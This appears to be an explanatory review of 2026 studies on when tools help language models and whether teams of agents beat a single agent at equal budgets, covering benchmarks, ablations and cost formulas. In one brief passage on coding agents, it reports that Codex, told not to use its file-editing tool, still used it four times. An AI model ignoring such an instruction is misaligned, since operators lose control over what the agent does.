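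*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools make comparisons with tool-free reasoning more sensitive to prompt wording, and recommends testing several wordings. The scaffold also matters. *AlphaDiana* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from two scaffolds, using two models and two benchmarks. Accuracy fell in three of the four model-benchmark pairings with the ZeroClaw scaffold and rose in three of the four with OpenCode.

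In one of the OpenCode tests, a Kimi model attempted each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME four times with the tool descriptions and four times without them. It gave 104 correct answers out of 120 with the descriptions and 116 without them, but it solved all 30 problems at least once with them and only 29 without. The tools seem to have made its answers less reliable, though they may have helped it solve one more problem.

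Zhang and colleagues' models were also small or mid-sized, and a calculator can do much less than Python. Their 33-point loss is therefore a poor guide to how tools affect the strongest agents of 2026, which are extensively trained to use them. The loss is also consistent with the large gains from Python on competition mathematics, where models fail many problems without it.

The overlap between what the models could do with and without the calculator is probably a more general result. Qwen3-4B solved 673 cases with a working calculator but not with an empty one, and it also solved 603 of these (89.6%) with chain of thought. The overlap was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The calculator added little because the models could already do most of the arithmetic.

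### Image agents that solved the same problems without tools

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of overlap in agents that answer questions about images. It studied two open systems, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write Python to crop or enlarge an image, or to calculate something from it. In one example, an agent had to say what a glove in a street-food picture was made of. Its program only reloaded and displayed the picture, and a model without tools also answered correctly.

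To find out which answers depended on tools, Guo and colleagues compared three settings:

- **With tools:** the agent runs as its developers released it.
- **Tools forbidden:** the same agent receives an instruction to reason in text and write no code.
- **Text-only model:** a separate model learns from the same pool of data as DeepEyesV2, with the tool steps rewritten as ordinary reasoning.

Let T, F and R be the sets of problems solved in these three settings. The share of tool-assisted successes that the agent or the text-only model could also achieve without tools is

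|T ∩ (F ∪ R)| / |T|

This came to 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme. Only 6.8% and 4.0% of their solved problems, respectively, needed the version with tools.

These percentages probably understate slightly how useful the tools are. A problem counts as solvable without tools if either of two tool-free systems gets it right, and some of those successes may be lucky. Guo and colleagues could check this by running the agent with tools a second time. If it solved only about 93% of the problems it had solved before, chance alone could account for the remaining 7%.

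Comparing scores directly avoids this problem and also shows little benefit. DeepEyesV2 scored higher with tools on six of 15 benchmarks and lower on nine. Some gains were large, such as the rise from 33.1% to 41.5% on TreeBench, a test of understanding real-world images, but some losses were large too. Of the questions on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it answered 9.3% correctly only with tools and 9.4% correctly only when tools were forbidden. It wrote slightly more with tools, at 445 tokens per question compared with 413 without them.

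Thyme's results show less about tools because it rarely used them. It called a tool on 804 questions, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2. Most of Thyme's answers in the tool-enabled setting therefore involved no tool, which by itself would produce a high overlap.

Guo and colleagues also tested which part of a tool call mattered. In a format-only ablation, they kept the agent's code but replaced its output with an empty placeholder. In a result-only ablation, they kept the output and removed the code. They then counted how often each version and the full agent were both right or both wrong on the same question.

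| DeepEyesV2: agreement with the full agent | Format only (%) | Result only (%) | Tools forbidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world images | 90.0 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Reading text in images | 93.9 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Charts | 90.8 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 82.9 | 77.7 | 76.8 |

DeepEyesV2 behaved more like the full agent when it kept only its code than when it kept only the output. Writing code may help because it makes the model spell out its reasoning, even if the code never runs. Thyme behaved slightly more like the full agent when it kept only the output.

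Empty tool results were disastrous for the model in Zhang and colleagues' test, which had been told not to do calculations itself, but they did little harm to DeepEyesV2 in the format-only test. The damage seems to depend on what else the agent can do.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that two open systems can't represent all agents. The tools in these systems also work mostly on an image the model has already seen. A search engine or a company database can supply facts that aren't in the prompt, so we expect less overlap with those tools.

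### Better tools and weaker models

How much a tool helps also depends on who made it and which model uses it. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, studied agents that operate websites. These agents normally click and type as a person would, but a tool can replace a whole sequence of clicks with one call. The researchers ran five models in three frameworks, each with and without its tools:

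- **Hybrid-Agent** uses interfaces written by people, with an average of 437 per website.
- **WALT** uses about eight tools per website, written by GPT-5-mini.
- **SkillWeaver** uses about 88 tools per website, written by GPT-4o.

The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, on WebArena, a benchmark of five simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map.

| Model | Hybrid-Agent | WALT | SkillWeaver |
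|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | +19.6 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | +16.5 | +2.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | +14.6 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | +12.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |

Human-written interfaces helped every model. Tools written by a model gave consistent gains only to models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. Lou and colleagues compare this to transferring knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one. A two-point change is only about 15 tasks, so the small losses for GPT-5 could be noise.

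To test this explanation, Lou and colleagues had stronger and weaker models write tools for one website in WALT and one in SkillWeaver. On WALT's forum, GPT-5-mini succeeded on 38.6% of tasks without tools. Its success rate fell to 31.6% with tools written by GPT-4o and to 33.3% with tools it wrote itself, but rose to 43.0% with tools written by GPT-5. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model, improved with all three sets of tools.

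Hybrid-Agent's gains from tools partly reflect a weak baseline. GPT-5 scored 49.9% on WebArena with Hybrid-Agent's tools, but 52.9% in WALT's framework without tools. One difference is that Hybrid-Agent doesn't normally show the model screenshots. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots on the shop's administration site, the gain from tools shrank from 10.9 points to 6.0.

SkillWeaver's tools also tended to be too specific. Many performed long sequences of actions for a single task, and the agents never called a large share of them. Lou and colleagues recommend tools that carry out short, predictable operations and leave the planning to the agent. They also rewrote SkillWeaver's programs as plain-language instructions. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the programs or with neither, probably because it could ignore a bad step. GPT-5-nano didn't benefit in the same way.

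Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, found a similar interaction between the model and the quality of its tools. They compared 13 existing tools from the OctoTools project with their OpenTools collection of 42, across 15 benchmarks ranging from visual puzzles to medical questions. They tested both sets with a ReAct agent and with the OctoTools agent.

| Setup | GPT-4o mini (average %) | GPT-5 mini (average %) |
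|---|---|---|
| No tools | 42.2 | 73.5 |
| ReAct, 13 tools | 49.3 | 74.2 |
| ReAct, OpenTools | 58.2 | 78.1 |
| OctoTools agent, 13 tools | 45.8 | 71.1 |
| OctoTools agent, OpenTools | 56.0 | 75.8 |

Both tool sets helped the weaker model. With the older set, the stronger model gained less than a point using ReAct and lost 2.4 points using the OctoTools agent. The newer set helped it with both ReAct and OctoTools.

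Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to more reliable tools, but OpenTools also covers more tasks and includes specialised programs such as maze solvers. Their experiment doesn't separate reliability from coverage. They also selected a suitable subset of tools for each task, so the results don't show what happens when an agent has to choose among all 42.

### The cost of a large tool set

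An agent with many tools pays for them even when it doesn't call them. The scaffold normally puts every tool's definition into the context each time it runs the model. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, estimate the cost for a company agent with 120 tools, an average of 395 tokens per definition and a conversation of 30 turns:

120 × 395 × 30 ≈ 1.42 million tokens

This is the total before caching, which lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed. Even with caching, the tool definitions take up 47,400 tokens of the context window on every turn, or about 24% of a 200,000-token window. A single server for GitHub, with 93 tools, can take up about 55,000 tokens. These counts come from developers' reports and vary with the length of the tool descriptions.

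One remedy is to show the model short summaries of the tools and load a tool's full definition only when it seems relevant. In Sadani and Kumar's simulation, this cut the tokens used for tools by 95% per turn. They did not run live agents, so they did not test whether agents would still complete their tasks.

A long list of tools also makes it harder to pick the right one. In *JTPRO*, Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues at Oracle (2026) tested models on the same 121 requests with about 500 tools available and then with about 1,000.

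| Model | Right tool, 500 tools (%) | Right tool, 1,000 tools (%) | Fully correct call, 500 tools (%) | Fully correct call, 1,000 tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 62.7 | 62.4 |
| o3-mini | 70.8 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.8 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 58.2 |

All three models chose the right tool less often from the longer list, but only o3-mini's drop was large. With 121 requests, the smaller differences may be due to chance, and GPT-5's rate of fully correct calls, with both the right tool and the right arguments, barely changed. Ghoshal and colleagues compared each call with a reference answer instead of running it, so a different tool that would have worked counted as an error.

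Some mistakes came from tools with nearly identical descriptions, such as `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list`. The researchers used a model to study failed calls and rewrite the instructions and tool descriptions. With 1,000 tools, this raised GPT-5's rate of fully correct calls from 62.4% to 73.6%. Showing only the 20 most relevant tools helped less, because similar tools could still appear together. Developers could also divide the tools among several agents, but coordinating the agents would add overhead.

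Models also call tools they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models called a tool in 19.8% of cases where none of the available tools was relevant, and the error rate for open models reached 37.5%. Telling a model to make fewer calls isn't a reliable solution. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that such instructions also reduced calls on hard tasks where the model needed them.

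Removing unnecessary tools may be safer. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested this on 25 tasks with three tool servers, one for monitoring data and logs, one for team chat and one for project management. GPT-5.3-Codex solved eight tasks with all three servers, nine with only the monitoring server and six with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine, nine and five under the same conditions. The samples are tiny, but removing the chat and project management servers did not appear to reduce the number of tasks either model solved.

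### One tool for a coding agent

Coding agents usually have a command line and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested whether agents need all of these. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, each in three setups: with its standard tools, with a command line but no editing tools, and with only `execute_code`, which runs Python and command-line programs.

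The agents attempted each of 93 computation tasks and 100 software repairs from SWE-bench three times. The table compares `execute_code` with the cheaper of the other two setups, with costs adjusted for caching.

| Agent and task | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computation | 0.0 | −24.6 |
| Codex, computation | +2.5 | −6.7 |
| Claude Code, repairs | −1.7 | +14.4 |
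| Codex, repairs | +0.3 | −19.9 |

None of the changes in pass rate was statistically significant. The two largest cost savings were significant, but the other two changes in cost could be due to chance.

This tests redundant tools, since `execute_code` can also read, search and edit files. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the SWE-agent coding system scored 10.7 points higher with specialised tools than with a plain command line. Newer models may depend less on specialised tools, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

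The effect on cost depended on how each agent worked. Codex combined several operations in one script, which reduced its tool calls per repair from 22.9 to 17.1. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit and produced 40% more output tokens on repairs. Much of its extra cost came from tasks it failed. On the 49 repairs it usually solved with every setup, the difference was only 4.1%.

Yang and colleagues could not switch off Codex's editing tool, so they told Codex not to use it. In the `execute_code` runs they checked, Codex still made four recorded edits with the tool, compared with 344 in the standard setup.

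### When a tool is worth having

The formula used earlier for Humanity's Last Exam also gives the condition for a net gain. With K the share of questions answered correctly without the tool, s the share of wrong answers it corrects and h the share of right ones it spoils, accuracy rises only when

(1 − K)s > Kh

If a model is right half the time without a tool, the tool helps when the share of wrong answers it corrects is larger than the share of right answers it spoils. At 90% accuracy, the first share has to be more than nine times the second. Zhang and colleagues' counts imply that a calculator corrected about 32% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled about 45% of its right ones. Because the model was already right 85% of the time, the share corrected would have had to be almost six times the share spoiled for the calculator to help. If a model can't do a task at all without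 a tool, it has no right answers to spoil, so any success is a gain.

A developer also has to consider cost. If one more correct answer is worth V and the tool adds an average cost of C per question, the tool is worth having when

V × [(1 − K)s − Kh] > C

C includes both the tool definitions in the context and the tool calls. When Codex repaired software, the extra tools raised the cost without measurably changing accuracy.

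The same tool can help one model and make another's answers worse. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) gave models access to a program that simulates water chemistry, which they could not easily work out in text. Five of the stronger models gained between 15.0 and 41.5 points over their better score without the tool. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 40.5% to 23.5% with the tool, mainly because it often failed to give any answer. When the researchers removed the overhead of navigating with the tool, it reached 47.0%.

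## What have systems with a lead agent and subagents achieved?

Teams with a lead agent have beaten single agents on difficult web searches and finished them sooner, but they have usually used more tokens. In three tests from 2026, teams of Claude models scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher on BrowseComp than the same model alone.

The lead agent in these systems plans the work and checks its progress, unlike the manager in AutoGen's group chat. In many such systems, each subagent has its own context window, so the lead agent can receive a short summary of a search without reading every page the subagent opened.

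### How Magentic-One plans and replans

Microsoft researchers built Magentic-One on AutoGen 0.4. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a lead agent, the Orchestrator, and four agents that work under it:

- **WebSurfer** operates a web browser. It turns each request into a single action, such as a click or a search, and returns a screenshot and a description of the page. It can also answer questions about a long document, which saves the Orchestrator from telling it to scroll down again and again.
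- **FileSurfer** opens PDFs, Office documents, audio and other files in a read-only viewer.
- **Coder** writes Python programs and corrects them when they fail.
- **ComputerTerminal** runs those programs, along with other commands. It has no language model.

The Orchestrator therefore chooses among four agents instead of dozens of browser and file actions, and the agent it picks chooses from its own short list of actions. This might reduce the confusion that long tool lists cause, but Fourney and colleagues did not test that separately.

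One of their example questions asks which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. Magentic-One handles a task like this in six steps:

1. The Orchestrator writes a task ledger, which lists the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and some educated guesses. Here the birthplaces need looking up, the distances need working out, and Honolulu would be a sensible guess for the westernmost city.
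2. It reads a description of each agent and adds a plan. WebSurfer might find the birthplaces and their coordinates, and Coder might write a program to compare them. The agents don't have to follow the plan exactly.
3. It fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the task complete? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next? What should that agent do?
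4. It sends the instruction, reads the reply and fills in the progress ledger again.
5. Whenever it detects a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes two, it considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. Every agent then clears its context and starts afresh.
6. It stops when it judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts, and gives an answer or its best guess.

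Clearing the contexts removes failed attempts that could mislead the agents, but it also removes any useful detail the Orchestrator left out of the ledger.

### Magentic-One's results in 2024

Fourney and colleagues used three benchmarks. GAIA's test set has 300 questions that call for browsing, reading files and writing code. AssistantBench has 181 test questions that take a person several minutes on the web, such as which supermarkets near a Chicago park sell a ready-made salad for under $15. WebArena has 812 tasks on simulated websites.

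| System | GAIA (%) | AssistantBench (%, with partial credit) | WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 baseline | 6.7 | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o | 32.3 | 25.3 | 32.8 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview | 38.0 | 27.7 | Not reported |
| Best other system, October 2024 | 40.5 | 26.4 | 57.1 |
| People | 92.0 | Not reported | 78.2 |

Magentic-One was statistically tied with the best systems on GAIA and AssistantBench, but well behind the leader on WebArena. Its strength was generality, since the same five agents ran on all three benchmarks, while each leading rival had results on only one. The gap between Magentic-One and the GPT-4 baseline doesn't measure how much using a team of agents helps, because the baseline used an older model and lacked most of the tools.

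Fourney and colleagues suggest that the Orchestrator's overhead is worthwhile on long tasks but causes errors on short ones. The AssistantBench results fit this, since Magentic-One trailed the best rival on easy questions and beat it on hard ones. The GAIA results don't, since Magentic-One with o1-preview was slightly ahead of the best rival at the easiest level and behind it at the two harder ones.

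In ablations on GAIA's 165 validation questions, replacing the Orchestrator with AutoGen's group chat lowered performance by 31%. The agents and their tools stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a team with tools needs planning and progress checks. But the change removed both ledgers, the loop detection and the explicit instructions at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

Removing any one of the four other agents lowered performance by 21% to 39%, with the largest drop for FileSurfer. These ablations are weak evidence about teamwork, because removing an agent also removed its tools. A single agent that lost its file viewer would also do worse on questions about files. The remaining agents sometimes worked around the loss. For example, without Coder and ComputerTerminal, FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output.

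Fourney and colleagues believed that Magentic-One's multi-agent design was a main reason for their results, but they did not compare it with a single agent that had all the tools and both ledgers. They left measuring the design's advantage over a single agent to future research. Magentic-One also needed dozens of model calls for most problems, which could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes per task.

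### Anthropic's Research system

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described the agents behind Claude's Research feature. The lead agent plans an investigation and saves the plan outside its context window, because the window loses text after 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents that search at the same time, each on a different part of the question. When they report back, the lead agent decides whether to create more. A separate agent adds citations to the finished report.

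Magentic-One divides the work by tool, with one agent for the browser and another for files. The Research system divides it by topic, so several subagents may use the same search tool on different parts of a question. When Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, the system found them by dividing the companies among its subagents. A single agent searching one company at a time failed to find them.

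On an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative improvement, and Anthropic gave no absolute scores, so the rise could have been from about 10% to 19% or from about 50% to 95%. Anthropic said teams do especially well on questions with many independent parts, so a test with many such questions would favour them.

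The two systems also didn't use the same number of tokens. In Anthropic's usage data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If the test followed the same pattern, the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. The result is still useful to a customer who will pay more for a better report, but it doesn't show whether the extra agents used those tokens better than one agent would have. To find out, Anthropic could have let the single agent keep searching until it had used as many tokens, or had it write several reports and choose the best.

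Anthropic attributed the gain mainly to a team's ability to use as many tokens as a problem needs. In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

This finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that more tokens would raise any given agent's score by a predictable amount. A better searcher may use more tokens because it follows more leads, and may also choose better ones. The effect of extra tokens also depends on the model. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

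In 2025, there was still a practical reason to use several agents, because one agent can read only until its context window is full, and each subagent adds a new window. By 2026, context compaction let a single Claude agent continue through 10 million tokens, so Anthropic could compare teams of agents with a much stronger single agent.

### The same model alone and as a team

Anthropic's system cards for three 2026 models give BrowseComp scores for a single agent and for several kinds of team. Each single agent could use up to 10 million tokens per question. The table shows each model's best-scoring team.

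| Model | Alone (%) | Best team (%) | Gain (points) | Team | Token limits for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 4.2 | Lead agent that waits for its subagents | None for the lead; a 200,000-token window for each subagent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 5.3 | Lead agent that works alongside its subagents | 1 million per agent, with no cap on the number of subagents |
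| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 3.1 | Ten agents with the same tools, one of them the lead | 1 million per agent, or 10 million in total |

Opus 5's scores come from a pre-release version without some of its safeguards, so its single-agent score differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's main BrowseComp test. Anthropic advises using these scores only to compare one agent with a team. With a team, an older model, Opus 4.6, improved from 83.73% to 86.57%, according to Anthropic's corrected figures. The system card for Mythos 5.1, which came after Opus 5, includes a multi-agent coding test but no BrowseComp section.

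Mythos 5 alone missed 12% of the questions, while its best team missed 6.7%, or 44% fewer. Picking the best of several teams slightly exaggerates the benefit, but Anthropic found that every team setup for Mythos 5 beat the best single-agent setup.

The best teams for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had no overall token limit, so they could spend more than the single agent was allowed to. Three other comparisons set the team's total limit at or below the single agent's:

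- **Opus 4.8, five agents:** with a total limit of 5 million tokens, the team scored 85.4%, compared with 84.3% for one agent allowed 10 million. The difference is about 14 questions out of 1,266, which could be due to chance.
- **Mythos 5, ten agents:** with the same 10-million-token limit as the single agent, the team scored 4.2 points higher, or about 53 questions.
- **Opus 5, ten agents:** this is the team in the table, which gained 3.1 points, or about 39 questions, under the same total limit.

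The last two differences are probably too large to be chance. But agents can use fewer tokens than the limit allows. One agent may stop at 2 million tokens after settling on an answer, while ten agents use a million each. Anthropic found that both token use and the score rose with the number of agents. These tests therefore show that a team can use tokens that a single agent leaves unused, but not that it gets more from each token.

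The most successful arrangement also changed from model to model. With Opus 4.8, the best team had a lead agent without search tools, which sent out subagents and waited for all of them to return. With Mythos 5, that arrangement was slower and used more tokens than the alternatives, because the slowest subagent held up every round and each new subagent had to use tokens to learn the background. The alternatives kept agents running, so they remembered earlier work and could message one another. Anthropic had also limited Opus 4.8's lead agent to 20 long-lived subagents, while Mythos 5 could create any number on BrowseComp.

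### Speed, and a test on software

Teams save the most time on hard questions. Anthropic grouped the BrowseComp questions by how often earlier Claude models had answered them correctly. On questions those models got right at least half the time, a team of ten Mythos 5 agents was slower than one agent, with a median of 0.8 times its speed. On harder questions, the team was typically 1.6 times as fast. Across all questions, the team took less than half as long in total, because a few very long searches account for much of the time.

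Anthropic calculated these times from token counts and tool-running times, so that busy servers wouldn't affect them. The method changed between models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic timed the longest chain of dependent work across the team, and the ten-agent team was 2.7 times as fast as one agent. For Opus 5, Anthropic used the time of the busiest agent, and the speedup was 5.9. If two agents each work for five minutes and the second can't start until the first has finished, the job takes ten minutes, but the busiest agent has worked for only five. Part of Opus 5's apparent advantage may come from this change in method.

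Anthropic used 166 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks to test whether teams also help with software. In each task, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way, without internet access or tools for recovering the original code. Hidden tests check the result. Every agent had a limit of 1 million tokens, so a team of five could use five times as many tokens as one agent.

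With Opus 4.8, a team of three agents reached a score of 60% about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent, but their final scores were similar. With Mythos 5, a team of five reached 60% about 3.2 times as fast as a single agent and finished 7.9 points higher.

A separate test suggests that the extra tokens could account for that whole gain. Anthropic had a single Mythos 5 agent work on each ProgramBench task five times in a row, continuing from its earlier code with a new limit of 1 million tokens each time. Its score rose from 84% after the first round to 93% after the fifth, a gain of 9 points. Anthropic did not design the two tests to be compared, so the match is only approximate. Still, the Mythos 5 team's main advantage here seems to be speed, since five agents can use 5 million tokens at the same time.

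### Runs with a thousand agents or more

Developers have also used far larger teams. In 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build an operating system. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, and that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours.

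Neither run was compared with a single agent, so they only demonstrate what large systems can do. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work. One agent running without a break would need about 100 years to do the same, so nobody could run that comparison directly. A smaller experiment could give, say, ten agents and a hundred agents the same total number of tokens to work on a problem both groups might solve.

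The two tasks also need different amounts of coordination. The parts of an operating system have to work together, so the agents have to write compatible code. A mathematical proof that a computer can check needs less coordination, because thousands of agents could try different approaches independently and only one proof would have to pass. Much of the benefit would then come from the number of attempts and the checker, as with the systems that write many answers and keep the best.

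### When to use subagents

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work and change it only when they see where it struggles. Once developers have decided to use several agents, it recommends a lead agent with subagents in most cases. This arrangement suits work that divides into clear, short tasks that don't depend much on one another. In a code review, for example, one subagent can look for security flaws while another checks whether the tests cover the new code.

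Agents that stay active from one assignment to the next may suit longer jobs. If a company is moving a large codebase to a new framework, an agent that has learned how one service works can keep migrating it without having to relearn it each time. However, two agents might edit the same file or make incompatible changes.

A subagent can also check another agent's work, as the Safeguard does in OptiGuide. Anthropic warns that the checker needs specific criteria. If its only instruction is to decide whether the work is good, it will tend to approve whatever it receives.

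Anthropic also recommends dividing work by the information each agent needs, not by the type of work it does. Magentic-One divides work by type when Coder writes a program and must get WebSurfer's findings from the Orchestrator. Each such handoff can lose details. In Anthropic's code-review example, a security subagent may find a flaw in the login system that changes what another subagent should report about the software's design. The second subagent receives this finding only if the lead agent identifies the connection and passes it on.

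In 2025, Anthropic considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, including most coding. The Mythos 5 result on ProgramBench shows that teams of agents can now speed up some coding. But in Claude Code, the main agent still writes and edits the code, and it uses subagents to search large codebases or investigate separate questions in the background.

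The same reasoning suggests when to use a single agent instead of subagents. If each subagent has to wait for the one before it, the system uses several context windows and saves no time. If the lead agent has to pass most of what it knows to every subagent, separate windows no longer keep the context short. A single agent with the same tools would avoid the handoffs, provided the work fits in its context window or can be compacted without losing information the agent needs.

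## Does a team beat one agent with the same tools and budget?

It depends on the task. In the broadest test with tools, teams did far better than single agents on financial research and far worse in a crafting game. The average difference across six benchmarks was close to zero. In tests without tools, one agent usually matched or beat a team with the same reasoning-token budget.

### What has to be equal

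A team may beat one agent only because it calls the model more often. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a fair comparison should record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers, and calls to tools or checkers.

No experiment can equalise all six, so *PACE* proposes a rule for unequal budgets. A comparison shows that a team does better than a particular single-agent system only if that system used at least as much of the chosen resource as the team. If a single-agent system did just as well as the team while using no more of that resource, that is enough to show that the team brings no gain.

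In one of the experiments that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average across 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. A debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%, but a majority vote over the answers those agents gave before debating reached 74.7%. The vote also used strictly less computation, because it skipped the debate.

At equal token cost, the vote could include many more than five answers, because every debater also has to read the others' messages. If each agent reads only the previous round, a debate among K agents over T rounds costs as much as

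k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes itself. For five agents, two rounds and r = ½, k is 20.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these standards to nine published studies. A team had beaten a single pass by one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared once the agent could answer several times and vote. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget. On average, the single agent did better in eight of the studies and the team in one. Anthropic did not use a baseline of this kind when it measured a 90.2% gain for its Research system.

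### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents on work that requires tools. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four team arrangements, with the same prompts and tools. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

Each team had three working agents. In centralized teams, the lead agent ran up to five rounds, and each subagent could take three steps per round. Decentralized teams debated for three rounds, also with three steps per agent. Hybrid teams used the centralized design but also had subagents exchange some messages. For independent teams, the system joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

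The scores below are averages over the models. The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent (%) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level analyst's questions | 34.9 | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8 | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
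| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9 | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4 | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2 | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Kim and colleagues explained the two extremes by examining what the agents did. One PlanCraft task was to make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job needed doing. The other two agents added messages that used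 up the budget.

On Finance Agent, a single agent researching a merger searched the news, then the company filings, and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another, so its research was too narrow. A centralized team assigned regulation and news to one agent, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, and the lead agent combined their findings. Unlike the steps in crafting, which each depend on the one before, these parts can be researched independently.

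This explanation is plausible, but the independent teams' results suggest that coordination was not the main benefit. Their agents exchanged no messages and still gained 57% on Finance Agent, about 70% of the centralized team's gain. Most of the improvement may therefore come from searching more widely. The grading could also have helped, because Finance Agent checks answers against an expert's list of points, and three answers joined together may cover more points than one.

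### Were the budgets really equal?

Kim and colleagues report that they gave every system the same maximum number of steps, and that each used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task on average. Other figures in their paper are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three subagents with three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralized teams averaged 27.7.

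The token figures support the same conclusion. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded at almost the same rate overall (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens, although the count may include prompts and messages as well as reasoning.

If the teams did have more computation, the rule in *PACE* makes their losses more convincing and their gains less convincing. Teams did worse than single agents on PlanCraft and SWE-bench despite taking more turns. On Finance Agent, the extra turns may explain part of the teams' gain, and the obvious control would be a single agent with 45 steps.

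### Do teams stop helping above 45%?

Kim and colleagues also looked for a general rule. They fitted an equation that predicts a system's success rate from 19 quantities, including the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score. Two of its terms give the effect of adding agents:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

Here P is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, they expect extra agents to lower the score.

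Some individual results fit well. GPT-5-nano repaired one of 20 programs alone and seven with a lead agent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 14 to ten. There is also a simple reason to expect such a limit. By the same reasoning as for tools, a round of discussion that corrects a share s of wrong answers and spoils a share h of right ones helps only while accuracy is below

s / (s + h)

But this limit depends on s and h, and the argument gives no particular reason for it to be 45%. If discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it raises accuracy whenever the starting accuracy is below 80%.

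The benchmark averages don't follow the rule closely either. Single agents scored 31.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, well below the limit, but the best arrangement added only 2.9 percentage points. On Workbench, single agents scored 62.9%, well above the limit, and decentralized teams still gained 3.5 points.

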